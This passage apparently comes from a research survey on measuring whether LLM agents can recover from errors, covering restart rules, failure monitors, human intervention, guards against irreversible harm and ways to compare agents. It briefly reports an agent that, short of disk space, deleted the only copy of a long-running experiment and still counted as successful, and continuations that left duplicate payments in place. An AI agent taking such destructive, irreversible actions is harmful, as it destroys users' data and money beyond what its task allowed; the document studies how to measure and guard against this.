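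*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together. It was built for a different purpose, to help developers find the component that needs fixing. The paper defines a decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, assuming that later actions are also corrected. This standard is closer to P*(s) than to V(s), so there is no reason to expect a decisive error to coincide with the largest drop in the agent's own chance of success.

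Three experts made the Who&When labels by reading the records. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. The best automatic method identified the labelled step only 14.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods are more useful in aggregate. In one hand-built system, all three methods they tested identified the agent that made the most decisive errors, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

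Even without success curves, the choice of definition affects which step is labelled as the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model reread 88 of the Who&When runs and mark the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 37 of them, this fault came before the decisive error that the experts had marked. Wang and colleagues expected some difference, because a fault can occur before the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

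Labels are attractive mainly because reading a run takes far less work than continuing it hundreds of times. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) extends the Who&When approach to coding runs that average 120 steps. Its annotators don't have to test their corrections by re-running the agent, and they see suggestions from three language models before they decide. This saves time, but the human labels may pick up the models' tendencies, which differ from model to model. In Shen and colleagues' study, the two GPT-6 models gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, but GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21.

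### What a restart gains

A success curve can also show when an agent should give up and start again. Suppose an agent has used t of its 100 steps. If it starts afresh, it has 100 − t steps left, and its chance of success is R(100 − t), which Shen and colleagues estimate as the share of the eight original runs that succeeded within that many steps. The measured restart point is the earliest step at which a fresh start is better than continuing by at least 0.10:

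R(100 − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ 0.10.

The researchers used the curves to calculate how often an agent would succeed under different restart rules. They averaged these success rates over all runs of the selected tasks, including those that succeed without a restart.

| When the agent starts again | Larger agent | Smaller agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 | 0.50 |
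| At the largest drop | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| At o3's label | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The comparison favours the rules based on curves because it assumes that they never interrupt a run that is about to succeed. The rules based on labels do restart successful runs, as often as the labelling model marked a mistake in one. On the larger agent's failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's label would succeed 32% of the time, compared with 29% at the measured restart point and 20% at the point of no return. The GPT-6 labels therefore lose the comparison because they interrupt successful runs. The GPT-5.5 and o3 labels have the further problem of coming late, after 39 and 44 steps on average, which leaves fewer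 steps for the new attempt.

The gain at the measured restart point is also somewhat inflated. Of the larger agent's 47 failed runs, 30 have a restart point, but 13 of those restart points are at step 0. Continuing from step 0 is the same as starting afresh, so any measured difference is sampling error, and no rule could be used at step 0 to identify which runs will fail. Excluding these 13 restarts lowers the expected success rate from 0.57 to about 0.52, which is still well above 0.44 and about the same as the rate from restarting at the point of no return.

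Shen and colleagues then tested the 30 restart points by starting eight fresh runs from each. These runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. Their results for each run show that the whole gain came from the later restart points.

| Restart point | Fresh runs | Success after restarting | Estimated success if continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 104 | 26% | 27% |
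| Step 2 or later | 136 | 49% | 25% |

Where a restart was a real choice, it roughly doubled the chance of success. This is the strongest practical result in the study, but the method isn't usable in practice because nobody would run hundreds of continuations to decide whether to restart once. The result shows how much a way of estimating V(h) with less compute could help.

### Which failures the curves describe

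The selected tasks are of middling difficulty for the agent attempting them, so the counts of cliffs and erosion don't represent coding failures in general. The larger agent failed 380 of its 1,200 runs, and only 84 of these were on the selected tasks. Another 224 were on tasks that it never solved in eight tries. In most of those runs, its chance of success was presumably close to zero from the start, so no step could lower it much.

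Exact replay also excluded about a quarter of the chosen runs, typically because a command printed random values that differed the second time. This could bias the results if such runs tend to fail differently. Both agents are Qwen models using the same program, and the four models that provided the main labels are all from OpenAI. One person provided all the human labels, so the study can't measure how much careful readers would differ. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same 30 failed runs and agreed with the person on half of them, either by marking the same step or by also finding no mistake.

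The values also describe the agent and its history rather than the task. In one run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, no continuation from step 19 succeeded, although the agent hadn't yet edited any of the project's files. All four OpenAI models read the record and found no mistake. When Shen and colleagues restarted the same agent from scratch with the remaining 81 steps, it solved the task in seven of eight runs. The project was as easy to repair as before, but the agent could no longer repair it with that history in its context.

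## Which definition suits which use in studying agent runs?

People measure recoverability to inform decisions such as whether to stop a run, help the agent or block an action. Each decision depends on a different quantity, so a measure that suits one can be misleading for another.

### Stopping a run or starting again

Stopping a run gives up its remaining chance of success, V(h). If the only benefit is saved computing time, a threshold on V(h) is a suitable rule. As with the finite penalty for failure, the cut-off is a ratio, here what the saved computing time is worth divided by what a success is worth.

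Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tested a rule of this kind on three small language models in a crafting game, TextCraft, and a simulated online shop, WebShop. After each of the first six rounds, a simple classifier uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the run will fail. The run ends if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The user sets a recall target, the share of eventually successful runs that must survive all six checks. The researchers calibrated the thresholds on one group of tasks, chose the combination that saved the most on a second group, and tested it on the rest.

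With a recall target of 90%, the rule saved 60.2% of the generated text in the best TextCraft setting and 54.9% in the best WebShop setting. With a target of 95%, it saved 45.0% and 41.5%, respectively. In the weakest of the six combinations of model and environment, it saved 24.7% at the 90% target and 13.6% at the 95% target. Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target throughout.

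To certify a recall of 98% with 95% confidence, a user needs at least 149 further successful runs, and the rule must abort none of them. Certifying a recall of 99% with the same confidence takes at least 299.

Ruan and colleagues measured only the savings and didn't test whether using them for new attempts would help. A low chance of success alone doesn't justify starting again, because a fresh attempt must have a better chance with the remaining budget, as in the restart rule of Shen and colleagues. After the wrong diagnosis in the database repair, the agent has a 20% chance of success. It should start again if enough commands remain to give a fresh attempt a 60% chance, but not if so few remain that a fresh attempt would have only a 10% chance.

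Jain and Vedam (2026) show in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that a failure monitor's accuracy doesn't determine whether restarting at its alarms raises the success rate. Suppose half of an agent's runs would fail, and a monitor with 90% accuracy raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and in 10% of the others. Restarting at every alarm discards five runs per 100 that would have succeeded and starts 50 new attempts. The overall success rate falls by 5 points if none of the new attempts succeeds and rises by 35 points if 80% do.

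Jain and Vedam also prove that knowing only that a run hasn't succeeded yet can't be enough to decide whether to continue or restart it. For example, one agent might always finish at step 11, while another finishes at step 1 or never. After ten unsuccessful steps they may look identical, but with one step left, the first should continue and the second should restart. In their data on selected issues from the SymPy library, an apparent gain of 2.29 points from restarting one model came from a single failed run, and restarting another model led to a loss of 42.29 points. By their deliberately cautious test, none of 103 comparisons had enough data to show which action was better.

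Larger data sets suggest that early warnings mostly reflect how hard the task is. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. Its monitors could rank runs of different tasks to some extent. But when they compared successful and failed runs of the same task after 20,000 tokens, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.50, no better than chance. A low score therefore mostly meant that the task was hard. Ruan and colleagues also pool different tasks in their accuracy figures, so difficulty may explain part of their early signal. In that case, aborting would still save computing time, but retrying would gain little because the task would be just as hard.

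Srinivasan and colleagues then replayed different rules under a shared token limit. Restarting runs with low scores solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting at random, almost entirely because it left runs on easy tasks alone. Letting every run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 settings. Shen and colleagues' restarts roughly doubled the chance of success at some points. The two results are compatible because Shen and colleagues had measured V(h) with many continuations instead of guessing it from one unfinished run.

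A restart has a clearer advantage once an attempt has failed. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a failed attempt as leaving errors in the agent's context that make the next attempt less likely to succeed. With success rates of 76.1% for a clean attempt and 11.3% for an attempt after a failure, three attempts solve 98.6% of tasks if the agent clears its context each time and 81.2% if it doesn't. The 98.6% figure is too optimistic because the calculation treats clean attempts as independent, while Srinivasan and colleagues found that repeated attempts at the same task mostly had the same outcome.

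Whether continuing or restarting is better also depends on the agent. In the mathematics experiments of *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), always continuing led Muse Spark 1.2 to solve an average of 9.74 fewer trials than choosing the better action at each checkpoint, while always restarting led to only 0.57 fewer. For Claude Opus 4.8, always continuing was better than always restarting, with 2.24 fewer solved trials compared with 3.14 fewer.

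An operator may also be able to go back part of the way. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) had a computer-use agent retry failed tasks from various earlier points in the run. With the same number of retries, every starting point partway through the run beat starting over, and the advantage was largest when few retries were available. Keeping the work already done can help too. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system that raised the share of solved coding tasks from 66.6% to 71.8% by passing an aborted run's edits to the next attempt, while a completely fresh start reached 66.8%.

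A strict yes-or-no label is of limited help in deciding whether to restart a run. If the run is in a dead end and a restart restores a clean state, restarting can't lower the chance of success. But operators can seldom prove that a run is in a dead end, and many runs worth restarting aren't in one.

### Stepping in after an error

Instead of stopping a run, an operator can help the agent or wait to see whether it corrects itself. In *When to Intervene?*, agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 32.8% in web tasks (66 of 201). The median time to recovery was two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the longest recovery took 78 steps. These figures are a good reason to wait a few steps before interrupting. An advantage of a yes-or-no record of recovery is that annotators can produce it from existing runs without restarting the agent.

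Like a hard label, such a record doesn't show how likely the recovery was. A negative label means only that the annotators saw no recovery before the run ended, so an agent that ran out of steps gets the same label as one that destroyed its data.

The record also doesn't show whether the recovery affected the outcome of the task. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 20.6% of those in which they corrected none, and 18.0% of those in which they corrected only some. Correcting only some errors apparently did little to help, though harder tasks may produce both more uncorrected errors and more failures.

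The most serious omission for deciding whether to step in is how much help would improve the chance of correction. The researchers trained a predictor that identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would go uncorrected, depending on the model. They propose directing help to those errors but didn't carry out any interventions. Suppose an agent corrects error A 60% of the time alone and 95% with help, and error B 5% of the time alone and 10% with help. An operator following the predictor would help with B, where help adds 5 percentage points, rather than A, where it adds 35.

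In the SecondChance experiments, Dokme and colleagues resumed models from saved errors with four levels of help, using about 1,437 runs at each level. The models corrected the error in 28 runs without help, in 33 when told that they had made a mistake, and in 33 when also told where it was. With detailed repair guidance, they corrected it in 151. An alarm that only warned the agent would have been almost useless here, even if it had identified every uncorrected error.

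The unaided rate of 2% isn't comparable with the 54.8% above. Dokme and colleagues selected errors that had changed stored data and still needed repair, while *When to Intervene?* also counts slips such as typing into the wrong field, which an agent often notices at once.

The suitable quantity is therefore the agent's chance of success with a particular kind of help minus its chance without it. Canale and Soulis's comparison with a control measures a difference of this kind. An operator who can't run the continuations can at least measure how well the available help has worked in the past for each common type of error.

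### Guarding against irreversible harm

A success score can miss damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the build, and the run counted as solved on the benchmark. In SecondChance, 84 continuations completed their task in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

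V(h) and P*(s) do not necessarily fall when an agent causes such damage, because the task is still achievable. The definition of a dead end can still cover the damage if we change the goal from finishing the task to restoring whatever needs protection. After the agent deleted the directory, it could still finish the build with high probability but had no chance of restoring the experiment.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) uses a broader version of this idea, in which a state is irreversible if no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the starting conditions. This is too broad for most office work, because even the state after an agent sends an email its user asked for counts as irreversible. A practical guard therefore needs a list of what it must protect.

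With such a list, a yes-or-no rule has strong advantages over a graded one. Permanent losses accumulate. If each step has a chance ε of causing one, the chance of avoiding any loss for N steps is (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is 37%, even though a graded rule that allows up to a 1% risk per action would permit every step. A rule such as "never delete the last copy" also requires only checking whether another copy exists, not estimating how the agent will behave later.

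A monitor may also have no chance to act after an error. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 recorded runs state by state and, for nine errors, found the exact point at which correction became impossible. That point was always the erroneous action itself, so a monitor that waits for a falling success estimate would have been too late for all nine. Another 14 errors could still be fixed at the end of the run, so a guard needn't treat every error as urgent.

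The security condition effectively bans actions that are certain to cause a permanent loss, but it is too permissive to serve as a guard against actions that might cause one.

The best objection to a ban is that it blocks useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated customer service. Its guard uses a hand-written list of how to undo each tool's effects. It scores an action near 1 if another tool call reverses it, lower if the reversal leaves a loss such as a cancellation fee, and 0 if nothing reverses it. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the guard blocks anything below 0.80, so the graded score becomes a yes-or-no rule.

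On airline tasks, the guard raised average task reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models. Across all three task types, however, it raised the reward in only 8 of 18 cases, and on retail tasks it lowered the reward of one of the stronger models by 0.24. Kang and colleagues point out that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. Their results therefore give an idea of how much such a guard can lower task reward, but not of how much harm it prevents.

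Their score is also less meaningful than a probability, because whoever writes the list chooses the weights, and using the weakest step's score ignores how risk accumulates across steps. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of being undone would score 0.9, although the chance of undoing all ten is only 35% if the steps are independent. A guard can also ask the user to confirm a doubtful action instead of refusing it. Kang and colleagues built this option but give no comparative results for it.

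A yes-or-no standard also suits checking a repair. Bang and colleagues count a state as restored only if it looks the same as before and replaying the remaining actions of a successful run still completes the task. The replay matters because a hidden settings file may have changed even though the screen looks identical.

### Comparing agents and environments

The agent's own chance of success depends on both its skill and the situation it is in. If one agent succeeds after 60% of its errors and another after 30%, the first may be better at recovering, or it may make milder errors.

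Starting both agents from the same saved states removes this ambiguity. In SecondChance, GPT-6.1-sol and Llama-3.3-70B both continued from 18 errors in phone-company tasks, each with a known fix. With repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol completed the whole recovery in 13 cases. Llama corrected 10 of the errors but completed no recovery, because it never fulfilled the user's request.

Even from identical states, one agent may do better than another just because it is more capable in general. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) therefore compares each model's result after a fault with the same model's result without one. Suppose agent X succeeds 80% of the time from a clean start and 40% after an error, while agent Y succeeds 40% and 30% of the time. X is the better choice for getting the work done, but Y keeps three quarters of its clean-start success rate, compared with half for X. Reporting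 both the success rate after an error and the share retained lets readers compare agents on either measure. Clean runs also differ from one another by chance, so as a control the study scores pairs of clean runs in the same way.

Computer-use models that succeed more often from a clean start also tend to recover more often from failed states. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates, but training can produce exceptions. More training on successful clean runs raised one model's clean-start success from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. After training on examples of recovery, a model that solved only 24.5% of tasks from a clean start recovered from 14.9% of Kimi-K3's failed states. Kimi-K3 itself recovered from fewer of those states, although it solved 66.9% of tasks from a clean start.

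An evaluator needs the best goal probability P*(s) to compare environments or to find out whether the agent or the situation caused a failure. Nobody can test every policy, so the evaluator has to use a stand-in for P*(s).

A known solution is the strongest evidence of recoverability, because it proves that P*(s) is above zero, or equal to 1 if no outcome depends on chance. The solution must reach the goal the evaluator cares about. All 18 phone-company errors had a known fix, but for 14 of them Dokme and colleagues didn't know whether a complete recovery was possible.

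Where no solution is known, the success rate of the best of several agents gives a lower limit on P*(s), apart from sampling error. This limit can be far below the true value. For 12 of the 57 errors that Dokme and colleagues knew how to fix, the estimate from the best of all their models would have been zero. The estimate can also be too high, because picking the best of many noisy results favours lucky agents. If 12 agents each have a true success rate of 20% and run five times, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them succeeds three times or more. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the best agent on half of the runs and measuring its success rate on the other half.

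The self-recovery rates in *When to Intervene?* can't show that web errors are harder to correct than desktop errors, because the desktop agents used Claude and Kimi models and the web agent used GPT-5. The choice of model can make a difference similar in size to the gap between the web and desktop rates. On shared desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8%.

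### Summarising many runs

The simplest summary of an agent's reliability assumes that any error is fatal. If each of N steps is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the run succeeds with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps. The formula needs only one number, and it is correct for tasks in which every step is necessary and no error can be repaired. For most agent runs it is too pessimistic, because it counts repairable errors, such as a mistyped command, as fatal along with irreversible ones, such as a deleted backup.

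*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) describes a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. The binary definition identifies the failed state as a dead end, while the graded definition measures a contaminated run's chance of recovery, which depends on r and b. The table uses the paper's illustrative values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, with one intermediate value of r added.

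| Assumption | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any error is fatal | 5% | 5% |
| No recovery, r = 0 | 11% | 5% |
| Some recovery, r = 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
| Frequent recovery, r = 0.25 | 64% | 58% |

The rate of new errors is the same in all four rows, so the differences come entirely from what happens after an error. The probability that a contaminated run becomes clean before it fails is r/(r + b), which is 67% for r = 0.10 and 83% for r = 0.25. A developer could use the model to estimate whether preventing errors or repairing them would improve reliability more.

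Both models rest on assumptions that real runs may violate. For example, errors aren't independent. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Suppose 5% of all steps are wrong. If errors were independent, 8% of 50-step runs would have no errors. If a wrong step makes the next one 12 times as likely to be wrong, the same overall error rate leaves 19% of runs without errors, because errors cluster.

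The three-state model allows for clusters, but its rates are hard to estimate. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) fits a similar model, with separate contaminated states for errors that a program reports and errors that pass silently. The loss at any step in that model equals the share of contaminated runs times the severity of the contamination. The loss is therefore the same whether 20% of runs are contaminated and lose half of their accuracy or 40% are contaminated and lose a quarter. Because success rates alone can fail to distinguish slow recovery from severe contamination, the study checks how strongly its estimates of recovery speed and severity depend on each other.

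With more detailed records, a researcher can define more states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to recorded runs and calculates the chance of success within d steps by adding up, for each step up to d, the probability that the run is still going and then succeeds at that step. This predicts success under untested step limits, provided that the chosen states capture everything that matters about a run's history. That condition can fail when an agent keeps a wrong idea in its context but appears to be in the same state as an agent without one.

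An average can also hide differences between tasks. Rahman and colleagues report that agents completed the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, compared with 72% for software-engineering tasks alone. Almost three quarters of the runs came from command-line tasks, so the overall rate mainly reflects those tasks. A different mix of tasks would change the rate even if the agents behaved the same way.

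### Matching the measure to the use

In the table, the budget means the steps, tokens or time available, and the evaluator is the test, person or model that decides whether an outcome counts.

| Use | Suitable quantity | Assumed policy | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborting a run to save computing time | V(h) against the cost of continuing | This agent | Number of successful runs used to check recall; remaining budget; recall target and cut-off; success test |
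| Restarting or going back | V(h) against the chance of success from the new starting point | The agent that would continue | Continuations for each option; budget left for each; smallest gain that justifies a restart; success test |
| Stepping in | Chance of success with help minus chance without it | This agent, with and without that help | Runs with and without help; waiting time and remaining budget; smallest worthwhile gain; who or what judged the outcome |
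| Guarding against irreversible harm | Whether protected things can still be restored, yes or no | Best possible, using a stated list of actions | Number of cases checked; time allowed for restoration; any cut-off on risk; proof or test of restoration |
| Comparing agents | V from shared saved states, alongside success from a clean start | Each agent in turn | Saved states and runs per state; equal budgets; any cut-off for recovery; same success test for all |
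| Comparing environments | P*(s), or a known solution or best tested agent as a stand-in | Best known | Agents tried and runs for each; budget; any cut-off for "recoverable"; who or what verified the solution |
| Summarising many runs | Rates of error, recovery and permanent failure per step | The agents in the sample | Runs for each type of task; step limit; rule for calling a run contaminated or failed; who or what labelled the steps |
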